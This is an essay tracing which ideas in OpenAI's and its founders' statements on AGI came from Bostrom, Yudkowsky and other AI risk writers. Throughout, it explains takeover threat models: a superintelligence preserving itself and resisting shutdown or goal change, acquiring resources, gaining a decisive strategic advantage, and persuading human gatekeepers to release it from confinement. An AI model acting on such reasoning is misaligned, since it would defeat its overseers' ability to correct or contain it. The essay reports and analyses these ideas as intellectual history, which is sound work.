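# What OpenAI's Statements on AGI Took from AI Risk Writing

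## The texts compared and what counts as borrowing

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company founded in December 2015 by Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others. Its declared aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do, and to make the result good for humanity. The founders, and later the company, set out that aim in a series of public texts. In these they promise abundance, but they also discuss extinction, races between developers and machines that pursue the wrong goals, which is unusual for a technology company.

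Most of that language was older than OpenAI. From the 1990s onward, a small number of philosophers and programmers had argued that advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity. By 2014 they had a vocabulary, a few institutes and one widely read book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk and Altman both recommended in public. It is hard to tell which ideas they and their colleagues took from the book and which they could have picked up elsewhere, partly because Bostrom had himself taken so much from others.

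### Two bodies of writing

AI risk writing here means the books, papers and posts that make this case. The best known is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, starting in 2005. The book drew on a longer and less orderly body of work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who led the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky published mostly on mailing lists and blogs, so much of what he argued has no exact date or page number. The Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others started in 2014, did more to bring people together than to develop theory.

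The people at these institutes knew one another well. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, commented in detail on Bostrom's manuscript, and MIRI published a reading guide to the finished book. When Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, Bostrom's institute helped evaluate the applications, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. A phrase that OpenAI shares with Bostrom may therefore have reached the company through any of a dozen people.

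The earliest texts compared here predate OpenAI. Musk warned publicly about AI several times in 2014. In February and March 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, posted two essays on his blog about "superhuman machine intelligence" (SMI), his term for what Bostrom calls superintelligence. The founders announced OpenAI that December. In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short list of commitments. It includes the assist clause, a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first. Altman's "Planning for AGI and beyond" followed in February 2023, and "Our principles" in 2026. Musk and Altman wrote the early pieces in their own names, while OpenAI published the Charter as an organisation. An idea borrowed in Altman's blog is therefore not automatically borrowed in the Charter, even if he had a hand in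 both.

### Bostrom's book and its first readers

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about a flock of sparrows that decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper, but puts off working out how to tame owls until it has the egg. Two or three birds stay behind to work on that problem. Bostrom calls the human version of their task the control problem, "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". He expects humanity to get only one attempt at it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. He does not claim that a breakthrough is near, and he warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

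This academic book, dense with endnotes, became a *New York Times* best-seller. Musk promoted it on Twitter, saying that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates also recommended it. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) judged it by far the best work on the subject to date, more rigorous and comprehensive than earlier conference papers and journalism. Brundage was then a researcher at Arizona State University and later worked on policy at OpenAI.

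AI researchers were less receptive. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Khatchadourian quotes another leading researcher who said he did not worry about it for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Other objections were more specific. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so it cannot be improved in a single place, and one project could not plausibly race ahead of the whole world. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, suggested that growing complexity might block progress in AI research, and that the same obstacle could explain why whales and elephants, with their bigger brains, are not superintelligent.

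Still, attitudes changed quickly. In 2009 a panel of AI researchers at Asilomar in California mostly treated the intelligence explosion as an academic curiosity. In January 2015 Tegmark's institute brought AI researchers and safety writers together in Puerto Rico, and many prominent researchers signed the resulting open letter, which called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". In *A Difficult Topic*, a short piece written for publication around the time of that meeting, Bostrom (2015) still complained that many senior intellectuals had not heard of the literature, though this was no longer true of technology executives in California.

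This success makes borrowings harder to trace. Before the summer of 2014, a technology executive who wrote about superintelligence and human extinction had probably read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, or talked to people who had. A year later, he might have got the same ideas from newspapers alone.

### The ideas, and where Bostrom found them

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that performs far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest", so a chess program that beats every human does not qualify. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good had already described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could easily outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Wikipedia's article on superintelligence quotes Bostrom's definition, so a writer could reproduce it exactly without having opened Bostrom's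 book.

**Intelligence explosion and takeoff.** Good also supplied the argument that makes superintelligence seem likely to follow soon after human-level AI. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised a related idea under the name "singularity". Bostrom credits both men but avoids the word "singularity" because it had acquired too many utopian associations. Its use in an OpenAI text would therefore suggest borrowing from Vinge or the inventor Ray Kurzweil rather than from Bostrom.

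Takeoff is Bostrom's term for the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. He calls it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. To reason about the speed he uses a simple equation, in which *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* ("optimization power") is the effort going into improving it, and *R* ("recalcitrance") is how hard it is to improve:

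$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

While people are improving the system, *O* depends on how many of them there are and how hard they work. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes most of the effort, and *O* grows with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, but he does not rule out a slow one.

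Sympathetic readers noticed weak points in the argument at once. Katja Grace (2014) laid it out in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*, part of a weekly online reading group she ran on the book, and reported that she did not think it held. She thought the most controversial step was the fifth, which was that a high ratio of effort to difficulty before the crossover would either produce explosive growth by itself or mean that the crossover was close. She illustrated the crossover with Google. If the company's staff spent about 0.5% of their working time on searches, making its search engine 10% faster would save 0.05% of their working time, which is a very weak feedback loop. Grace traced the idea of recursive self-improvement, the feedback of an AI on its own development, to Yudkowsky.

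**The independence of intelligence and goals.** Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or maximising the number of paperclips in existence, although people tend to assume that a very intelligent machine would also be wise or kind, or would at least see that such a goal is pointless.

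Bostrom compares the orthogonality thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, without a desire, but the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral facts did motivate everyone who fully understood them, an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to understand them. Bostrom draws on Yudkowsky here too, in warning against assuming that alien minds have human motives. He quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive.

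The thesis is weaker than people often make it sound. It is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build, so a text that moves from "a superintelligence could want anything" to "a superintelligence will probably want something terrible" needs another premise.

**Instrumental subgoals.** Part of that premise comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so very different agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five in *Superintelligence*: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. The sand-counter will count more sand if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to preserve itself even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It could harm people without malice, because people use resources and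 might try to switch it off.

The idea of convergent instrumental goals came from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote, which credits Omohundro with "two pioneering papers" in 2008 and says "the underlying idea is the same". But Bostrom rejected Omohundro's phrase "basic AI drives", because a drive suggests an inner urge, and people file tax returns because it is useful, without having a drive to do it. This difference in wording helps with attribution. A later author who writes of an AI's "drives" was probably influenced by Omohundro, while "convergent instrumental" goals suggest Bostrom's influence.

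**Existential risk.** Khatchadourian dates the concept to a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, in which Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of this definition, a world in which humans survived forever under a machine tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had died. The term and its definition can be attributed to Bostrom, but the fear that a technology might end the human race is much older. Bostrom himself dates the first scientific analysis of such a risk to 1942, when Robert Oppenheimer worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

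A **decisive strategic advantage** is a lead so large that the project or AI holding it could achieve complete world domination. Whether anyone would gain such a lead depends on takeoff speed. Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the first satellite and the first human in space, and found that the leader was ahead of the next country by roughly 1 to 60 months. If takeoff lasts days, even a one-month lead would be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

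A takeoff of a year could produce the same result. Bostrom imagines two projects six months apart, each needing nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes at month twelve, the follower is still three months short of the crossover, and the leader can disable it. Bostrom calls the possible result a singleton, a single agency able to solve all major problems of global coordination. It could be a democracy, a tyranny or a dominant AI.

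When Grace (2014) opened this chapter to discussion in *Superintelligence 7*, Paul Christiano, who later led research on the alignment of language models at OpenAI, questioned the idea in the comments. He agreed that there was reason to expect such an advantage from a very rapid jump in capability, especially if most of the world did not see it coming, but without such a jump he saw little reason "to think of AI as exceptional". At least one influential OpenAI employee therefore knew the concept from the original and had formed his own view of it years before the Charter.

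**Alignment.** Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its makers or users intend. The word appears in none of the book's chapter or section headings. Bostrom instead uses "the control problem" and, for the narrower task of giving a machine human values, "the value-loading problem". The control problem is broader because it also includes ways of confining a machine whose goals are wrong, such as cutting it off from the outside world. "Alignment" spread around the time the book appeared, and MIRI used it in the title of a research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, at the end of 2014. Here too the idea is older than the term. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, once spoke of the need to keep the computer's goals "attuned with our own", and added that he was not convinced this would be difficult.

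### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the problem of common sources

Few of these ideas began with Bostrom. Ben Goertzel (2015), who builds AGI systems and had organised a conference with Bostrom in 2012, went much further in a review article also titled *Superintelligence*. He found that nearly all the book's core ideas had appeared "previously or concurrently" in Yudkowsky's thinking. In his account, Bostrom worked through loose arguments with the rigour of analytic philosophy, much as David Chalmers had done in 2010 for Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about the singularity.

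He concedes that this is a little unfair to Bostrom, who added much detail. It is also unfair to Good and Omohundro. A claim about fifteen years of mailing lists and blog posts is not easy to check, but its outline is consistent with Bostrom's acknowledgments and footnotes, and with Khatchadourian, who wrote that Bostrom did not intend the book as a work of deep originality.

One example shows how credit gets lost. Yudkowsky liked to say that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a mouse or a superintelligence. Bostrom used the comparison in his book, and Brundage noted in a review that Bostrom was following Yudkowsky. A few months later, the *New Yorker* quoted Bostrom making the comparison and did not credit Yudkowsky. A founder of OpenAI who used it in 2016 could have found it in any of these sources, and could have sincerely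 believed it was Bostrom's.

When an OpenAI text resembles *Superintelligence*, the resemblance alone supports only the claim that OpenAI borrowed from AI risk writing as a body. Attributing the borrowing to Bostrom also requires a citation, a phrase that only he used, or agreement with him on a point where he and Yudkowsky differ.

### Three grades of evidence

A **documented borrowing** is one supported by a citation, a letter, a surviving draft or the testimony of somebody involved. Altman's first essay of 2015 cites Bostrom's book by name and recommends it, so he clearly knew the book. The citation does not show that any particular sentence in the essay came from it.

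A **probable borrowing** is distinctive wording, or a distinctive argument, that appears earlier in a text the author can be shown to have read. In the same essay, Altman observes, without giving a source, that most goals could make use of resources that humans are now using. This is the resource-acquisition part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which appears in the Bostrom book Altman was recommending. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had made the same point earlier, so the borrowing from Bostrom is only probable.

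**Common stock** covers ideas and phrases available from several earlier sources, so a match doesn't show which source was used. "Intelligence explosion" is the clearest case. Good coined the phrase in 1965, Bostrom quotes the passage in his first chapter, Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with it, and the phrase had appeared in the *New Yorker* by November 2015. Anyone who uses it owes something to Good, but using it doesn't show that they borrowed from any of the later sources.

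A citation usually settles whether something was borrowed, but company statements rarely have footnotes. Most of the sorting therefore depends on weaker evidence, and the most useful is rare wording. Two people are unlikely to come up with "decisive strategic advantage" separately, but Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be for the benefit of all humanity uses such common words that a company might write something similar without having read him.

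Knowing which idea came first can rule out borrowing but can't prove it, and publication dates are a poor guide to when an idea began to circulate. Bostrom writes that many ideas from *Superintelligence* had become part of a wider conversation before he finished the book. Someone who expressed similar ideas in the spring of 2014 may have picked them up from that conversation, and may also have contributed to it.

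A shared order of argument can be good evidence of borrowing, but only where the author could just as well have chosen another order. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map of the book, lists the main supports for the book's conclusion in this order: a superintelligence would have the means to bring the earth's resources under its control, its abilities would not determine its goals, and many different goals would lead to the same subgoals. If another text made these points in the same order, with the same examples, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence. But some of the order is logically necessary, because an author has to allow that a machine's goals might vary before arguing that they might turn out badly.

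Acknowledgments of people who read drafts are the easiest evidence to overrate. If a company thanks a MIRI researcher for reading a draft, that shows he saw the text and had the chance to suggest changes. It does not show that he suggested any, that the company accepted them, or that he approved of what it published. Bostrom, for example, thanks Robin Hanson for extensive discussions, but in July 2014 Hanson published a post headed "I still don't get FOOM", "foom" being slang for a very fast takeoff. Hanson had the chance to influence Bostrom's book, yet he rejected one of its main arguments. Bostrom also thanks Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Musk's inclusion shows that he and Bostrom had talked before the book went to press, but not what they said or who was persuading whom.

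## Musk's warnings of 2014 and the demon remark

Musk seems to have started worrying about AI about two years before *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, traces the worry to a conversation with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They had met in 2012 at a conference organised by Peter Thiel, who had invested in both men's companies, according to The News International's *Elon Musk*. When Hassabis visited SpaceX that year, Musk told him that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis replied that Musk should add AI to these threats, because machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind "as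 a way to monitor what it was doing".

Business Insider, summarising an article in the *New York Times*, gives a sharper version of Hassabis's point. Mars would be a refuge only if AI did not reach it too, because AI would destroy the colony as well.

### From DeepMind to the August tweets

At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google, then run by his friend Larry Page, planned to buy DeepMind. Isaacson writes that Musk and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on a Skype call with Hassabis from an upstairs closet, and Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

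Musk also joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain able to think like a person. The investment became public in March 2014, and in June Musk explained his reasons on CNBC. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as wanting to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". He mentioned *The Terminator* in the same interview, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. The investor Roger McNamee told CNBC that worrying about AI was irrelevant in a world of mass surveillance and unwinnable wars, and that people would probably ruin the planet before the technology worked.

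Musk posted the tweet about AI and "nukes" on 2 August. He opened it by calling Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "worth reading", which documents a link to Bostrom, but he didn't say that the book had changed his mind. The nuclear comparison is weak evidence that he borrowed from Bostrom. Near the end of the book, Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, but people have been comparing dangerous technologies to the nuclear bomb since 1945.

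The Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* reproduces a second August tweet: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, and is then no longer needed. "Superintelligence" was the title of the book Musk had just recommended, but the boot loader image seems to be his own. It implies that humans might matter only as a step towards machines. Musk attributes a similar view to Page, who, by Musk's account, did not mind the prospect.

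### The answer at MIT

Musk gave his best-known warning about AI on 24 October 2014, while answering a question at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. His answer was unscripted, so we can't assume he chose each phrase carefully. Live Science reported that he was still so preoccupied with AI afterwards that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

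Musk began by saying that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. The word "existential" suggests the influence of AI risk writing and Bostrom's term "existential risk". Musk also had a direct connection to an organization that used the term. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge noted after the talk that he had joined its advisory board several months earlier. But Musk said "threat", and politicians had long used "existential threat" for a danger to a state's survival. He probably borrowed the word from the field, though it can't be traced specifically to Bostrom's book. The ranking itself may owe more to Hassabis, who had told him to add AI to the list of catastrophes he already had in mind.

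Musk then said he was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", to make sure that "we don't do something very foolish". Some of the coverage dropped the hedges. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported a call for an international regulatory framework, while the article on the Oxford Martin School's site left out Musk's sentence.

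This proposal is hard to find in the writers Musk had been reading. In his book, Bostrom wrote more about collaboration between AI projects than about regulators. Yudkowsky had argued in a 2008 book chapter that strategies requiring everyone to cooperate were unworkable, and he put his hopes in what a single group could do. The more likely source is Musk's own comparison with nuclear weapons, which already had national and international watchdogs. Running a rocket company and a car company, both in heavily regulated industries, may also have influenced him. No testimony supports either explanation, and Musk's phrase "increasingly inclined" suggests that he was still making up his mind.

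Musk then told the audience, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He recalled "all those stories" in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out. He added that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind.

### Demons, genies and the sorcerer's apprentice

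Writers had been using magic to warn about intelligent machines for decades. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, did so several times. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he retells Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know the words to stop it, and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it grants exactly what people ask for, which may be very different from what they want.

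Yudkowsky made the same point with a genie in his 2007 blog post "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes her far away from it, and the wish comes true when an explosion throws her body out. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "genie" as a technical term for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. He too worries that a machine might fulfil a command in a way nobody intended.

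In Musk's story, the magician summons something that was hostile from the start, and his mistake is to trust the barrier around it. The story is therefore about failing to contain a machine, whereas the genie stories are about giving it the wrong goal. Bostrom discusses containment at length and doubts that a superintelligence would stay confined for long, so Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book less than three months earlier, could have been popularizing that argument. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't attribute the danger to malice, and a demon is a very poor illustration of a machine that harms people without hating them.

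The nearest earlier match is in an essay that Wiener wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the paper did not print until 2013, the year before Musk spoke. Wiener warned that the genies would not willingly go back into the bottle and that people had no reason to expect them to be friendly. Like Musk's remark, the essay combines failed containment with a possibly hostile spirit, but the wording differs and nothing shows that Musk had read it. Bostrom used the image of a genie that cannot be kept in its bottle in a TED talk in March 2015, too late to have influenced Musk.

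None of these is close enough to Musk's remark to count as its source. Musk said he was thinking of stories everybody knows, and the demon, like HAL and the Terminator, is a familiar figure in popular culture.

### Whether the worry came from Bostrom

The evidence that Bostrom influenced Musk is mostly the August tweet and how quickly stronger language followed it. Before Bostrom's book came out, Musk spoke mildly of "potentially a dangerous outcome". Within four months of its publication, he was talking about nuclear weapons, existential threats and demons. The book may well have made him more alarmed, or at least more willing to sound alarmed in public.

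*Superintelligence* can't have started Musk's worry if the story about Hassabis is true. That story reached print in 2023, more than a decade after the conversation, and it depends on the memories of people with an interest in how it sounds. The June interview is better evidence because it was public at the time. In it, Musk gave danger as a reason for his investments, some weeks before the book was published. But Musk and Bostrom had talked before the book went to press, so the publication date alone doesn't rule out Bostrom's influence on what Musk said in June.

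The Christian Science Monitor reported that Musk also recommended James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. Barrat, a documentary maker, had interviewed Yudkowsky and Omohundro and explained their arguments in plain English. If Musk read Barrat first, he knew the main ideas of AI risk writing before he read Bostrom.

Hassabis was also familiar with this writing. He and his co-founder Shane Legg had spoken at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. He may therefore have been repeating the risk writers' argument when he talked to Musk at SpaceX. Musk's fear of AI probably did not come from Bostrom's book, but it could still have come from the circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

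In another account of their origin, Musk's views hardened through an argument with his friend Larry Page. Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, and Isaacson writes that he raised the dangers of AI there almost obsessively. At Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since that would be the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of being "speciesist", or biased in favour of his own species. Tegmark reported the accusation in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so Musk did not invent it for his later lawsuit.

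The date of the exchange is less certain. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk's testimony placed it in 2015. If so, the exchange might help explain why he co-founded OpenAI, but it came too late to explain his warnings of 2014. There may also have been more than one such quarrel. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, recalls that Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published in the spring of 2015, described him as fearing that Page "may very well be working on the end of mankind". His distrust of Page's work on AI was well established by then at least.

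### The testimony of April 2026

Musk testified on 28 April 2026 in his suit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. The judge later accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. "I've had concerns about AI for a very long time," Musk told the court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026). Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) attributes the more precise claim, that he had worried since college, to the opening statement of his lawyer, Steven Molo, which is not evidence.

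In Roytburg's report of the testimony, Musk said, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." His story was starker in court than when he told it to Isaacson. In the biography, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people. In court, according to The Ringer (2026), Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans, and that Page had replied "that will be fine as long as AI survives". These reports of the testimony mention James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, and Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, but not Bostrom.

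This version was useful to Musk. He had to persuade the jury that he had given his money for a particular purpose, and a long-held fear of AI supplied a motive. Tracing OpenAI's origin to Page also made a profit-seeking company the source of the danger, and Musk now accused OpenAI of having become one. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it. He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, was for-profit.

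Musk's 2014 tweets and his answer at MIT do not mention profit, and by then he had already invested in two commercial AI companies. He told CNBC in May 2023, about a year before he sued, that the profit motive could be dangerous, so that part of his argument predates the case. But he seems to have added this concern later, and his testimony is poor evidence that he had it from the start.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the opposite case in his opening statement. "He never cared about AI safety," he told the jury, according to Piedmont Exedra. The public record of 2014 makes that hard to believe, as does a 2023 interview in which Savitt's own client, Altman, called Musk a jerk but told the journalist Kara Swisher, "I think he does really care." In cross-examination Savitt suggested, more plausibly, that Musk's concern grew whenever somebody else was in charge. That fits what Musk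 told Hassabis from the closet in Los Angeles. He objected to Page controlling AI but, as far as Isaacson reports, did not ask DeepMind to stop building it.

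## Altman's two essays of 2015, line by line

Sam Altman posted *Machine intelligence, part 1* on 25 February 2015, four months after Musk spoke at MIT. Musk had been improvising, whereas Altman showed people drafts before he published, so Altman's wording is better evidence. In the essay, he explains why people should fear superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He had planned to write only about what to do, but the drafts convinced him that he had to give the reasons first. He promised the second part for the next day but published it the following week, when VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* connected it with recent comments by Musk and Bill Gates.

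### The book, the box and the draft readers

In a bracketed aside, Altman calls *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". The aside comes directly after he describes a machine that wipes people out because it has a use for their resources, so it ties the book more closely to the resource argument than to anything else in the essay. But Altman could also have met Bostrom's arguments outside the book. Katja Grace's group was summarising it for free on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. The timetable in *Superintelligence reading group* starts on 15 September 2014 and covers one section a week, so the group would have reached instrumental goals in mid-November and ways of confining an AI in early December.

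In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman also refers to Yudkowsky's work without naming him. He suggests that developers of advanced AI might have to work on computers with no network connection, then admits that "humans will always be the weak link in the strategy" and points the reader to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". These go back to 2002, when Yudkowsky played a confined AI in typed conversations with people who were sure they would never let it out. The first two people let him out, and he did not publish the transcripts.

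Altman's phrase "thought experiments" is slightly wrong, since these were games with real players, and he may have known them only by reputation. He could have found the general point in Bostrom, who writes that human gatekeepers "are not secure systems" when a superintelligence is trying to persuade them. Altman's reference to Yudkowsky's experiments is a documented borrowing from AI risk writing, but it doesn't show that he had read Yudkowsky.

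At the end of part 2, Altman thanks seven people for reading drafts of both essays, and singles out Dario Amodei with the words "especially Dario". Amodei was then a research scientist working on speech recognition at the Silicon Valley AI lab of the Chinese company Baidu. He later led research at OpenAI. Altman also thanks Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser. Karnofsky was running GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, and its offshoot the Open Philanthropy Project, which was looking into global catastrophic risks. He later sat on OpenAI's board. Muehlhauser was still the executive director of MIRI. The other readers included two partners at Y Combinator, Paul Buchheit and Geoff Ralston, and Patrick Collison, who ran the payments company Stripe.

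Muehlhauser, who had also read Bostrom's manuscript, is the most direct link to AI risk writing. Karnofsky was much more sceptical. In 2012 he had published a long criticism of Muehlhauser's institute, objecting that its writers ignored the possibility of building AI as a tool that gives answers and has no goals of its own. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the staff of his organisation, GiveWell, call Bostrom's book the most detailed argument for one particular risk, but say they do not endorse all of it.

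We don't know what any of these readers told Altman. He singled out Amodei, who worked on neural networks, but that isn't enough to credit Amodei with the essays' technical side, because Altman had studied computer science himself and was talking to other researchers. The only effect Altman reports from sharing the drafts is that he wrote part 1.

### A machine that does not care

Altman opens with the claim that SMI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk had said almost the same at MIT, so the ranking was already familiar by 2015. Altman thinks some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, are more certain to happen but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe". He is ranking dangers by whether anybody would survive, which is how Bostrom had taught people to think about existential risk. Hassabis's warning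 to Musk that AI would endanger even a colony on Mars uses the same reasoning. Altman's version is narrower than Bostrom's concept, since he writes only about extinction.

He then sets aside "the inherently evil sci-fi version" of SMI. He thinks it more probable that a machine indifferent to people would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could use resources that humans are using.

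Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues had made the argument in the same order in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a short paper for the institute that became MIRI. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they dismiss the robot rebellion as "the stuff of science fiction". They write that the "more plausible danger" is that AIs may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. For instance, AIs might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.

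This is the closest match for any passage in the two essays. Both texts reject the science-fiction story, present indifference as the likelier danger and attribute that danger to competition for resources. Muehlhauser ran the institute that had published the paper, so it could easily have reached Altman. But nothing shows that Altman had read it, and anyone correcting a popular misconception could naturally make these points in the same order. Altman probably took the argument from AI risk writing in general, and Bostrom's book and the 2010 paper are the most likely sources.

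Yudkowsky's best-known version of the thought is in a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. An AI neither hates you nor loves you, he writes, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom repeats the idea more drily, noting that people contain "conveniently located atoms". Altman doesn't mention atoms. In his version, as in the 2010 paper, humans are in the way because of what they use.

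Altman writes that people wash their hands without wishing ill to the bacteria, because they don't want bacteria to get in the way of their plans. The comparison seems to be his own. People wash their hands to protect themselves, not to get at the bacteria's resources, so it illustrates the claim he makes in the previous sentence, that a goal like self-preservation "could clearly benefit from no humans", better than it illustrates the danger of competition for resources. Bostrom likewise gives both reasons, that humans "might constitute potential threats" and that they "certainly constitute physical resources".

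### Survival as a subgoal

Altman then says that most work on machine intelligence involves a "fitness function", something the program tries to optimise. He expects that somebody will eventually give a program the fitness function "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody does, he writes, surviving and reproducing will probably be "a useful subgoal of many other fitness functions".

This is instrumental convergence in a programmer's vocabulary. Self-preservation comes first in Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, and Altman recommends Bostrom's book a few lines earlier, so he probably took the idea from Bostrom. Reproduction is not on that list. The closest earlier text is again the paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues, who argue that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would come to value reproductive fitness and put resources into reproducing instead of supporting humans. They cite Bostrom's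 2004 essay on evolution.

"Fitness function" comes from evolutionary computing, in which a programmer generates many candidate programs, scores each one and keeps the best. The fitness function is the score the programmer uses to select programs. A program that scores well need not have a high score as its goal, or have any goal. Altman writes as if the score and the goal were the same thing. The difference matters because Bostrom's argument is about agents that make plans, and a program that merely did well in selection might have no foresight.

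He supports the point by saying he learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs "often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways". This is the only evidence in the essay that he presents as first-hand, and he need not have taken it from a book, though Bostrom had published similar examples. In one, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Bostrom's book may have persuaded Altman because he had already seen harmless versions of the problem at Stanford.

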